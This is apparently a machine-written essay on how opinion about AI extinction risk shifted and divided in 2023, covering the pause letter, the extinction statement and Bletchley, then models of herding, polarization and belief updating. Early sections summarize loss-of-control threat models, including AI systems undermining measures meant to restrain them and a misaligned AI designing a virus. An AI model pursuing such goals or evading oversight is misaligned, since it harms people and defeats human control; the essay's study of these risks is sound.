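# Herding or polarization: how opinion on AI risk moved and divided in 2023

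## The 2023 dispute over AI extinction risk

The public dispute over AI extinction risk is about whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of control over its future, and how much governments should do in response. The worry is much older than the technology. Alan Turing touched on it in a posthumously published piece, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that he cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The issue became front-page news in 2023. Between March and November, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction, and 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration about the dangers of the most advanced systems.

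The three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, disagreed about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had won it for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio were both warning publicly that these systems might escape human control. LeCun called people who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers", as quoted by jai, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum.

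### What extinction risk from AI means

Most of the argument concerns loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define this as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both passive loss of control, in which people might hand over more and more decisions, and active loss of control, in which systems might undermine the measures meant to restrain them in pursuit of their own goals.

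An extinction estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Researchers often call it "p(doom)". Extinction is the worst of the possible outcomes, which also include humanity surviving but marginalized under AI systems it cannot overrule.

Bengio made the case for concern step by step in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post of May 2023. Human brains are biological machines, so machines with human-level intelligence are possible. A computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could copy itself onto other computers, pool what every copy had learned and read faster than any person. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. Someone could therefore build a superintelligent system, one smarter than people across the board, that sets its own subgoals to achieve the goals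 people gave it. If its goals did not reliably include human well-being, it might treat people as rivals for resources or as obstacles. Bengio's example is an AI told to fix climate change that designs a virus to kill much of the population, because nobody had made clear enough what counted as harm.

Bengio saw two main ways a rogue AI could come about. Once the method is public and the hardware cheap, a person who wants to kill on a large scale could build one deliberately. Or competing armies and companies could keep giving their systems more autonomy and produce one by accident. Bengio conceded that this shows only that a rogue AI could exist, not that one will, and that researchers may yet learn to align AI systems, meaning to make their goals match what people want. But he replied that nobody had managed it so far, and that a slight mismatch could matter a great deal once a system is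 far more powerful than the people around it.

Much then depends on how to treat an uncertain event that would cause enormous harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that an unlikely event can be just as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. A person can accept that argument and still think extinction is unlikely.

The least developed part of the case for extinction risk is the last step, from losing control of AI to human extinction. Researchers have described how one could lead to the other only in broad terms, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The report also notes, as a point against the case, that computer viruses have long spread in great numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. It found that experts disagreed widely about the chance of losing control within several years. Some thought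 it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. Views still varied widely in the 2026 edition, according to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy. In January 2025 there was broad agreement that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape control, but a year later Bengio and colleagues thought that current systems might be showing early signs of them.

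### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

The public dispute began with the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and became news on 29 March. The signers called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems stronger than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released about a week before the letter's date. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They also called for new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm and marks to help people tell synthetic media from real.

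The pause letter does not use the word "extinction". Its best-known passage is a series of questions about whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, and whether to risk losing control of civilization. Someone worried only about propaganda and jobs could have signed it in good conscience.

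More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March, and the institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Bengio, who founded the Mila research institute in Montreal, was the most eminent AI scientist on the list. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff said they had consulted experts when writing the text, such as Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. The other signatories first learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign. Staff also acknowledged that some signatories did not agree with all of it, and that somebody had added false names after an early leak.

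Opposition came within days, from two directions. Yao (2023) cited LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, as a dissenter on 30 March in an article about the letter, *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*. On 7 April, LeCun joined Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and earlier helped launch the Google Brain research group, in an online event titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). Both men thought a pause was premature. LeCun said it was very unlikely that people clever enough to build superintelligence would fail to give it good objectives (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*).

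The other objection came from AI ethics researchers, who study harms that automated systems already cause, such as discrimination and exploitative labour practices. The pause letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four rejected this use of their work. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

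Hinton, who had worked at Google for more than a decade, announced his departure on 1 May. In DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he said he left "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without considering the effect on Google. Hinton, who was 75, also told the BBC it was time to retire. He had not signed the pause letter, and in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* he rejected its central demand. "I don't think we should stop developing this stuff," he said, adding that if everybody in the United States stopped, China would get a big lead.

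The extinction statement followed on 30 May. It was sponsored by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. Formally titled the *Statement on AI Risk*, it is a single sentence saying that the world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signers that day. They included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leader from Meta had signed.

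The center's staff wrote that they kept the statement brief because people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks, and they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. By that account, the concern already existed, so the list of signatories would reveal opinion more than change it. But a long list of famous names can also persuade people who had no view before, and it is impossible to tell from the list alone how much it changed opinion.

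Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They granted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a rogue system wiping out humanity, but denied that preventing this was a global priority, arguing that people using AI negligently or maliciously would do serious harm much sooner.

On 1 and 2 November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Delegations from 28 countries, including the United States and China, and from the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), which recognizes a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and names misuse and loss of control as sources of that harm. The declaration does not mention extinction. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The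 senior advisers to the 2026 edition include Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, one of the May reply's three authors, so at least some opponents in the 2023 dispute later worked together.

### Attention, belief, policy and hostility

These events fit at least three accounts of opinion in 2023. Opinion may have converged on alarm through herding, in which people follow one another until most hold the same view. It may have split into opposed camps through group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking together. Or neither may have happened, and the events mainly publicized disagreements that people already had. Bengio himself noted "profound disagreements among AI scientists" on loss of control in the month of the extinction statement.

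"Opinion" covers several things that can change independently, including attention to an idea and belief in it. Attention to extinction risk certainly rose. Lazar and colleagues opened their reply by saying that 2023 was the year extinction risk "went mainstream", and pointed to references from 10 Downing Street and in a White House document. They spent the rest of the article arguing against the priority the signers gave it. Critics add to the coverage of an idea just as supporters do, so a rise in headlines is weak evidence that more people believe it.

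It is harder to tell how likely people thought extinction was, because signing either letter did not require giving an estimate. A signer of the extinction statement could sincerely want to reduce the risk whether they put it at 1 per cent or 50. Even people who give the same estimate may disagree about the reasons for it, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) illustrates. Someone might arrive at about 20 per cent because they feel ignorant and give even odds to every step in the argument, or because they think very powerful AI is inevitable and probably uncontrollable but expect it to be well aligned.

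People's views on the danger of AI did not always match their views on policy. Hinton feared the technology but opposed stopping it. Altman criticized the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where to pause, then signed a 22-word statement with hardly more detail, as Fortune (2023) observed. Bill Gates also signed the extinction statement, though ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) had listed him in April among the opponents of the pause. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus signed the pause letter, but The Decoder noted that his name was missing from the extinction statement at its release. Lazar and colleagues thought some of these combinations incoherent. They wrote that if industry leaders really believed their systems or the next ones might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. That inference holds only for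 people who think the danger is close, and Lazar and colleagues guessed that most signers did not think so.

Hostility between groups can grow without anyone changing their mind about AI. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe a quarrel between two stereotypes, "Ethics" for people who care mainly about present social harms and "Alignment" for people who care mainly about extinction. The tension had existed for several years before the pause letter drew attention to it. Members of the two groups support many of the same regulations, but each group has accused the other of bad faith.

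Bristow and colleagues also warn against sorting, in which a person's answer to one question predicts their answers to all the others. Sorting was far from complete in 2023. LeCun and Gebru both rejected the pause letter, but they did not belong to a single sceptical camp. Gebru and her co-authors wanted regulators to require transparency and accountability from AI companies, while LeCun and Ng mainly feared that a pause would slow useful work.

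### Three populations

The answer may also depend on whose opinion is measured. Prominent figures, the scientists and executives whom journalists quote by name, take positions that are easy to date and compare. But they speak with employers and reputations in mind, as Hinton's reason for leaving Google shows. They are also a tiny and unusual group. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award divided two to one, which is very little evidence of opinion across the field.

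Working researchers, the thousands who publish on AI without appearing in the news, can answer surveys anonymously and have less to lose by being candid. Field's 2025 survey, which *The Economics of p(doom)* summarizes, found that AI experts were polarized into two camps, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Because the survey was taken only once, after the warnings, it cannot show whether those camps formed in 2023 or already existed.

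The public encountered the dispute mostly through the news and through using chatbots. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future, and presented its statement as an affirmation of this growing public concern. Agreeing with a poll statement takes less conviction than resigning from Google, and people who agree may rarely think about the issue at other times. In the same year, famous scientists could have divided into camps while most researchers kept their existing views and the public grew more worried.

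## What herding and group polarization each predict

In herding, people follow one another to a single shared view, while in group polarization, members of a group talk one another into stronger versions of what they already thought. The two are fairly easy to distinguish when everyone can see what everyone else is doing. But people mostly watch their own colleagues and friends, and two communities that herd separately can reach opposite views. A survey afterwards might find the same two camps under either theory, so telling the theories apart requires examining how each process works.

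### How an information cascade works

In an information cascade, people follow the visible choices of others and stop acting on what they privately know. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the standard model. People decide in turn whether to adopt a behaviour, such as smoking, planting a new kind of corn or signing an open letter. Adopting is either right or wrong, with even odds at the start. Each person receives a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right answer with probability above one half. Each also sees what everyone earlier chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. The model assumes that everyone reasons flawlessly and wants to be right, not to fit in.

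Suppose each person's signal is right two times in three, and adopting is the right choice. The first person has only their own signal, so they follow it. The second person can infer that signal from the first person's choice. If their own signal agrees with it, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and they toss a coin.

Herding can begin with the third person. If the first two both adopted, the first must have had a favourable signal, and the second had either a favourable signal or an unfavourable one and a coin toss that came up for adopting. Together, their choices are stronger evidence than one private signal, so even a third person with an unfavourable signal should put the chance that adopting is right at 5/9, and adopt. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted regardless of their signal, so learns nothing from that choice and faces the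 same decision, as does everyone afterwards. If the first two made different choices, those choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

After two people, the probabilities are:

- Both adopt, starting a correct cascade: 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9.
- Both reject, starting a wrong cascade: 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.
- They split, and no cascade starts: 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/9.

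Each new pair after a split faces the same odds, so correct and wrong cascades stay in a ratio of five to two. In the long run, the herd is right with probability 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The chance that no cascade has formed after ten people is only about 1 in 1,800.

Someone who ignored the crowd and acted on a single signal would be right 67 per cent of the time, and the millionth member of the herd does only about five points better. If 101 people published their signals instead, the majority would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. People in a cascade still have their own evidence, but their choices stop revealing it once the cascade begins. If the later signatories of a petition were following the earlier ones, its thirty thousand names may therefore carry little more information than the first few.

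Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently found that rational people in such a sequence do what others are doing instead of using their own information, and that this leaves everyone worse informed. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, reviewed three decades of this theory and concluded that watching others can pool information efficiently as well as spread errors.

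A herd of this kind is also fragile, because it rests on the choices of about two people, however many followed, and everyone in it knows that. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that one piece of public news can break a long-standing cascade even if the news is slightly weaker than a single private signal. They offered a possible example from a New Mexico village where 84 growers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent two years later, when the villagers decided that it tasted worse. Herds that form because people punish dissenters or enjoy conforming become harder to break as they grow.

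If the first person's signal is even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second person defers to it, and so does everyone after. Bikhchandani and colleagues thought this result too stark to be realistic, but they expected a milder version to hold, in which experienced people who act early have outsized influence. In their model, someone with unusually good information who arrives late will trust it over the crowd and can break the cascade. For a technical dispute such as the one over AI, the model therefore predicts that outsiders will follow famous scientists more readily than other specialists do.

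The model also depends on people having only two options. If they announced probabilities instead, a first person with a favourable signal would say 67 per cent. The second would say 80 if their own signal was favourable and 50 if it was not, so listeners could infer their signal from either number. Information would keep accumulating, and the group would converge on the truth. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that behaviour converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, argued that this objection is not devastating for models of investors if the order of moves is not fixed in advance. Still, cascades should form more easily among signatures than among extinction estimates, because signing is a yes-or-no act and an honest estimate reveals more of what a person thinks.

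### Two herds facing opposite ways

If two communities face the same facts but neither sees the other's choices, each herds on its own and has a 5/7 chance of being right. The chance that they settle on opposite answers is 2 × 5/7 × 2/7 = 20/49, or about 41 per cent. Both are right 51 per cent of the time, and both are wrong 8 per cent of the time.

The members of the two communities began with the same odds, received evidence of the same quality and reasoned in the same way. Nobody talked, so nobody became more extreme by talking to people who agreed with them. Yet in two cases out of five, each community would be unanimous and the two would disagree. Herding can therefore produce rival camps without any group polarization. One of Bikhchandani and colleagues' opening examples was a local difference of this kind, in which teenagers take drugs at one school and refuse them at another.

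The chance of opposite herds depends on the quality of the evidence. It is about 11 per cent if private signals are right 90 per cent of the time, and it rises toward one half as signals approach pure noise. Evidence about an event that has never happened, such as human extinction, is presumably closer to pure noise.

News that reaches both communities brings them back into agreement. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often the herd ends up correct in a line of 1,000 people whose private signals are right three times in four. The figure is 81 per cent without public news and 98 per cent with an average of ten public signals along the way. For two separate communities, the chance of herding in opposite directions would fall from about 31 per cent to at most 4 per cent. A split that lasts through years of shared, credible news is therefore unlikely to be due to information cascades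 alone.

Herding might rest on reputation. In a reputational cascade, people voice the dominant view to keep the approval of others, whatever they privately believe. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines reputational cascades with informational ones, in which people treat others' stated views as evidence. It draws on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, people repeat a claim, the repetition makes the claim seem more plausible, and more people repeat it.

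Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built over more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. Alarming local news stories in 1978 prompted a resident, Lois Gibbs, to organize her neighbours. Officials who doubted the danger risked seeming callous. The state moved 239 families, President Carter ordered 700 more to be moved in 1980, and Congress passed a national clean-up law the same year. Kuran and Sunstein cite later studies that found no abnormal health trends among the residents. But they also say that availability cascades can force people to face serious problems they have long neglected.

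They use an imaginary conversation about Love Canal to separate the reputational and informational components. Two people say the place is dangerous. A third doubts it but agrees aloud to avoid looking stupid or heartless. A fourth hears three people express worry, does not realize that one is insincere, and becomes sincerely worried. The third person's reputational agreement has produced the fourth's informational agreement.

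Kuran and Sunstein also recognized that such processes can divide people. They wrote of "multiple equilibria", meaning that the same objective information can sustain very different patterns of belief, depending on which cascade starts. Nuclear power, for example, was widely accepted in France and widely feared in the United States. In a footnote, they suggested that law students at the University of Chicago met social disapproval for voicing liberal opinions on heated issues, while students at Columbia, Yale and Stanford gained approval for it. Liberal opinions were therefore heard more often at those three schools, even if the students who entered all four were much alike. Kuran and Sunstein presented this as casual observation and added that it would be valuable to know whether the differences lasted after graduation. That would be a good test, because opinions that fade once the audience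 changes were probably voiced for the sake of reputation.

People also divide over whom they trust. Some are sceptical of anything the government says about a risk, and others assume that the opposite of whatever a corporation claims must be true. A cascade can therefore spread quickly through one subgroup and never reach another. Kuran and Sunstein also noted that some people welcome general disapproval when it brings them admiration, or even leadership, in a dissident group. A scientist who mocks fears that AI will cause human extinction may lose standing with some colleagues and gain it with others.

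Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, which Sunstein (2000) recounts in *Deliberative Trouble?*, suggest how to detect the reputational part. Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth. Participants erred less than 1 per cent of the time on their own, but 36.8 per cent of the time when everyone else in the room, all secretly working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer. One ally who answered correctly cut the errors by three-quarters, and participants who could answer in private also made far fewer errors.

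A later experiment that Sunstein describes is closer to the case of rival camps. Participants who saw the others as members of their own group conformed most when they had to speak publicly. Those who saw the others as members of a different group conformed less in public than in private, perhaps because they liked being seen to disagree. So public statements may exaggerate both the agreement within camps and the distance between them. If concern for reputation explains much of the difference between camps, anonymous surveys should show a smaller one.

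### How like-minded groups grow more extreme

Psychologists discovered group polarization by accident. They had generally expected committees to compromise and avoid risks, but Stoner found the reverse in his 1961 MIT master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*.

*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes an experiment in which Stoner gave graduate students of industrial management twelve dilemmas. In one, a person with a secure job for life could leave it for a new company with an uncertain future. The students named the lowest probability of the company being financially sound that would justify the move. They answered privately, met in groups to agree on a unanimous answer, then answered privately again, knowing that they could depart from the group's decision. Twelve of the thirteen groups shifted toward greater risk. Of the private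 judgments, 39 per cent moved toward risk, 16 per cent toward caution and 45 per cent did not move.

Other researchers soon found problems on which groups became more cautious, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Groups moved further toward whichever they already favored, risk or caution, and the shift was largest where the initial leaning was strongest.

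Group discussion can also polarize political opinions. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, talked among themselves, as did people from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each group grew more alike, and the gap between the cities widened significantly.

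*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reported that opinions became more extreme and more uniform even when people stated them anonymously, so the shifts were not just for show. According to Harvard Magazine, some of the liberals had at first wanted to know what a climate agreement would cost the poor, and some of the conservatives had been open to civil unions. Sunstein said that this internal diversity "evaporated". The experiment was small, and strangers who meet to talk politics may behave differently from a research community. But Sunstein found a similar pattern among American appeals judges. The difference in voting between Democratic and Republican appointees was 10 per cent on mixed panels and 30 per cent on panels made up entirely of one party's appointees.

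Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarization, and there is good evidence for both. One is that a like-minded group has a limited pool of arguments. If five people each know three reasons to worry about AI and one reason not to, and their reasons only partly overlap, then after talking, each might know nine reasons to worry and three not to. The reasons to worry now outnumber the others by six instead of two, and each person feels surer. They have all responded sensibly to real information, but they have missed that a different group would have given them different reasons.

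The other explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves, and to be seen, as holding a certain place relative to the group. Someone who thinks of himself as bolder than average may discover in conversation that he is ordinary, and take a bolder position to regain his place. When several people do this, the whole group shifts. Hearing others' positions without any discussion produces about half the usual shift, so arguments cannot be the only cause. But this doesn't establish social comparison, because other people's positions are also evidence about who is right. Sunstein (2002), in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, adds another explanation: people who learn that others agree with them become more confident, and confident people tend to take more extreme positions.

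Sunstein distinguishes group polarization from cascades. In a cascade, people fall in line with an existing tendency, whereas in group polarization they move further in the same direction. Cascades also depend only on the fact that others believe something, while limited argument pools work through the reasons people give. Group polarization can happen through a cascade, when members give way one after another during a discussion. But it can also take a group past the position of any of its members, which simple following cannot do. In a study of punitive damages that Sunstein ran with two colleagues, 27 per cent of juries awarded at least as much as their highest individual juror had wanted before deliberating. This figure is probably higher than it would be for other kinds of decision, because jurors who argued for larger awards had a rhetorical advantage.

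Group polarization is a shift of opinion within one group, whose members become more alike as they move. Sunstein calls the term "somewhat misleading" for this reason, since "polarization" usually means that a society has split in two. Group polarization splits a society only where groups lean in opposite directions and talk mainly among themselves. Two such groups can start with nearly the same opinion and end far apart. If most groups lean the same way, group polarization pushes them further that way, and the population as a whole will seem to be herding.

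Group polarization is stronger when members share a strong identity, like one another or have a rival group to define themselves against. A group also becomes more extreme when moderates leave, even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers who survey different people each time may therefore mistake these departures for changes of opinion.

In experiments with mixed groups of six, three people from each extreme, discussion by contrast moved members toward the middle. They moved most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the ancient town of Sodom lay, and least on familiar public questions such as capital punishment, where everybody had already heard the arguments. If an AI dispute was new to most people in early 2023, their opinions on it should have been easier to shift then than after several years of argument.

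Group polarization is harder to test on extinction estimates because they have no clear middle. In these experiments, "extreme" means far from the middle of the scale shown to participants. A group of researchers whose estimates average 10 per cent leans toward safety if its members think of 50 per cent as the middle, but toward alarm if they believe most of their colleagues would say 1 per cent. The theory predicts that discussion will lower the group's estimates in the first case and raise them in the second. It is easier to test on questions with a clear middle, such as whether people agree or disagree with a statement.

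### Other routes to a split

Opinion can also divide without herding or group polarization. In bounded-confidence models, people average their opinions only with those of others whose views are already close to their own. For example, six people might start with extinction estimates of 5, 15, 25, 60, 70 and 80 per cent. If each listens only to those within 20 points, after one round the lower three all say 15 and the upper three all say 70, and they stay there. Each cluster is tighter than before, but the two are no further apart on average. If they listen to anyone within 40 points, all six reach 42.5 after four rounds. In both cases nobody ends up outside the group's original range, as they can in group polarization.

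Biased assimilation works through evidence instead of conversation. People accept findings that fit their views and look for flaws in the rest. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 40 per cent and another at 60, and both read the same two studies, one alarming and one reassuring, of equal quality. If each person triples the odds in favour of the conclusion they prefer after reading the study that supports it, but multiplies the odds the other way by only 1.5 after reading the other study, the first person's estimate falls to 25 per cent and the second's rises to 75.

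Even ideal reasoners can move further apart for a while after seeing the same evidence. A Bayesian updates beliefs by the rules of probability, starting from a prior, which is the probability they hold before seeing the evidence. Suppose one Bayesian's prior for extinction is 1 per cent and another's is 50, and both see a finding that triples the odds. The first moves to about 3 per cent and the second to 75. The gap between them grows from 49 percentage points to 72, even though both moved in the same direction for the same reason. With enough good evidence, the two would eventually agree.

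Differences in trust are harder to resolve. Suppose two people both start at 20 per cent and hear the head of an AI company warn of extinction. One thinks an insider has no reason to exaggerate, so she triples the odds and ends at 43 per cent. The other thinks the warning is a sales pitch and treats it as evidence against the risk, so he divides the odds by three and ends at 8 per cent. Kuran and Sunstein described this kind of selective trust, and more news from the same source will push the two further apart. This can happen without a like-minded group around either person, though a group may well have taught them whom to trust.

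### Measuring a split

Several measures help to distinguish these possibilities, and each of them misses something.

The shift in the median measures how far the middle answer moved. The overall median can stay the same while a population divides, if the two halves move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Researchers therefore need each group's median as well as the overall one.

Dispersion is how widely answers are spread. It is usually measured by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. On a five-point scale from 1 to 5, variance is 0 if everybody gives the same answer, 2 if answers are spread evenly over the five points, and 4, the highest possible value, if half the people choose 1 and half choose 5. Variance does not reliably show whether opinion has split into two camps. If half the people choose 2 and half choose 4, the variance is only 1, which is lower than the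 variance of an even spread with no camps.

A distribution of answers is bimodal when it has two separate peaks with few people between them. Bimodality doesn't show who is in each peak, since strangers who happen to disagree can produce the same shape as two organized camps.

The distance between groups is the difference between their averages, and it helps to measure it alongside the spread inside each group. For example, two groups of equal size might start with answers on the five-point scale spread evenly from 1 to 4 in the first group and from 2 to 5 in the second. After each group holds its own discussions, the first is split evenly between 1 and 2, and the second between 4 and 5. The distance between the averages has grown from one point to three. The variance has fallen from 1.25 to 0.25 inside each group but risen from 1.5 to 2.5 across the whole population. The Colorado experiment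 found this pattern. Someone who studied only the first group would report growing consensus, even though the pooled answers show growing disagreement.

The distance between extinction estimates also depends on the scale used. The Bayesians who started at 1 and 50 per cent grew further apart in percentage points, but the ratio between their odds did not change.

Sorting means that one answer predicts another, or that group membership predicts answers. It can rise while the totals for each question stay the same. Suppose 50 out of 100 people think extinction is a serious danger and 50 favour a pause in AI development. If the answers are unrelated, 25 people hold each of the four possible combinations of views. If they are perfectly sorted, the same 50 people say yes to both questions and the other 50 say no to both. The totals are identical in both cases, but only the second population has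 two camps.

Even all five measures together may fail to separate the theories, because opposite cascades and group polarization look almost the same in a survey. Telling them apart depends largely on other evidence. The direction of movement is one clue, because group polarization moves a group further in the direction it already leaned, while a cascade follows whoever acted first, even if most people's private evidence pointed the other way. A cascade should also weaken when modest but credible news arrives, and an information cascade should weaken when people start to explain their reasons. If reputation is holding a camp together, its members will sound less united in anonymous surveys. If a limited pool of arguments drove two groups apart, bringing their members together should narrow the gap, at least on questions they have not already argued over for years.

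The predictions in the table are for groups of similar size, after the process has had time to run. An asterisk marks a result that fits more than one row.

| Process | Median | Dispersion | Bimodality | Distance between groups | Sorting by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cascade across the population | Everyone shifts the same way* | Falls overall* | One peak* | Shrinks* | Weakens* |
| Opposite cascades in isolated communities | Groups move apart*, in directions set by early movers | Falls within groups, rises overall* | Two peaks* | Grows* | Strengthens* |
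| Group polarization, groups leaning opposite ways | Groups move apart*, each further the way it leaned* | Falls within groups, rises overall* | Two peaks* | Grows* | Strengthens* |
| Group polarization, groups leaning the same way | Everyone shifts the same way*, past the original median | Falls within groups | One peak* | Depends on which group shifts more | Little or no change* |
| Bounded confidence with a narrow threshold | Each cluster stays inside its starting range | Falls overall* | Two or more peaks* | Little or no change* | Strengthens* |
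| Biased assimilation, or different trust in sources | Groups move apart*, often further the way they leaned* | Rises overall; need not fall within groups | Two peaks* | Grows* | Strengthens* |
| Same evidence and trust, different priors | Everyone shifts the same way* | May rise at first, then falls overall* | Any separate peaks merge in time | May grow at first, then shrinks* | Weakens in time* |
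| No change of mind; existing views become visible | No change | No change | No change | Little or no change* | Little or no change* |

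## What prominent researchers said, and whether they moved

If AI researchers had cascaded toward alarm in 2023, those who had doubted the danger would have joined the worried ones or stopped commenting. If they had polarized, doubters would have become more dismissive and worried researchers more worried. LeCun, Ng, Hinton and Bengio have commented on the risk often enough, and for long enough, to show which of them changed their views, in which direction, and what preceded the change.

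### Before 2023

Bengio and LeCun both dismissed extinction scenarios in 2018, when the writer Martin Ford interviewed them for his book *Architects of Intelligence*. Bengio said he was not concerned by warnings from people like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He thought it fine for some people to study the question, but said such scenarios were "not compatible with how we build AI right now", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*. LeCun told Ford that nobody should worry about the "Terminator scenario". In September 2019 he debated the point with Bengio and Stuart Russell on Facebook. He expected mistakes like those with early jetliners, which lost wings, and early cars, which had no seat belts, but he denied there was a high risk of accidentally building an existential threat.

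The AI Impacts collection is a draft whose compilers warn of errors, and it wrongly lists Sam Altman as a signer of the pause letter. But it cites the book or conversation that each quotation from Bengio and LeCun came from, so readers can check them.

Ng had held a similar view since at least 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Hinton told the podcaster Steven Bartlett, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, that he had been slow to recognize some of the risks. He said he had always seen that armies could use AI to build weapons that choose their own targets, but had recognized only "a few years ago" that machines might soon become smarter than people, a risk that others had seen 20 years earlier.

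None of the four was publicly warning of extinction before 2023. LeCun and Ng were sceptical before the pause letter, and Bengio initially shared their view.

### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Hinton traces his change of mind to his work at the beginning of 2023 on how analog computers could run large language models on about 30 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. An analog machine's knowledge is tied to its own hardware, as a person's is to one brain. Copies of a digital model can pool what they learn by sharing their numerical settings, while people have to talk or write. Bengio also stressed this advantage. Hinton became nervous when he realized that digital intelligence "might just be better" than the human kind, as he put it in a conversation with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, transcribed by The Singju Post.

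Other people became involved slightly later. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, Hinton recalled that around March 2023 he started talking to others who feared the existential threat, and that they encouraged him to go public. By this account, they changed what he was willing to say more than what he believed. They may have acted like the ally in Asch's experiments, whose presence made it easier for participants to contradict the rest of the group.

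Bengio attributed his change of mind to ChatGPT in an October 2026 open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He wrote that he had long minimized his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, which he called "motivated reasoning". He had told himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote and that somebody else would find the fixes in time. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he realized that the field was much further along than he had assumed and had no method of controlling what it was building.

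This fits what he said in 2018, when he rejected the scenarios because of how people built AI at the time. That reason weakened as the systems changed. He made the same point about speed to American senators in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), noting that the most advanced model of 2019, GPT-2, could not reliably count to ten.

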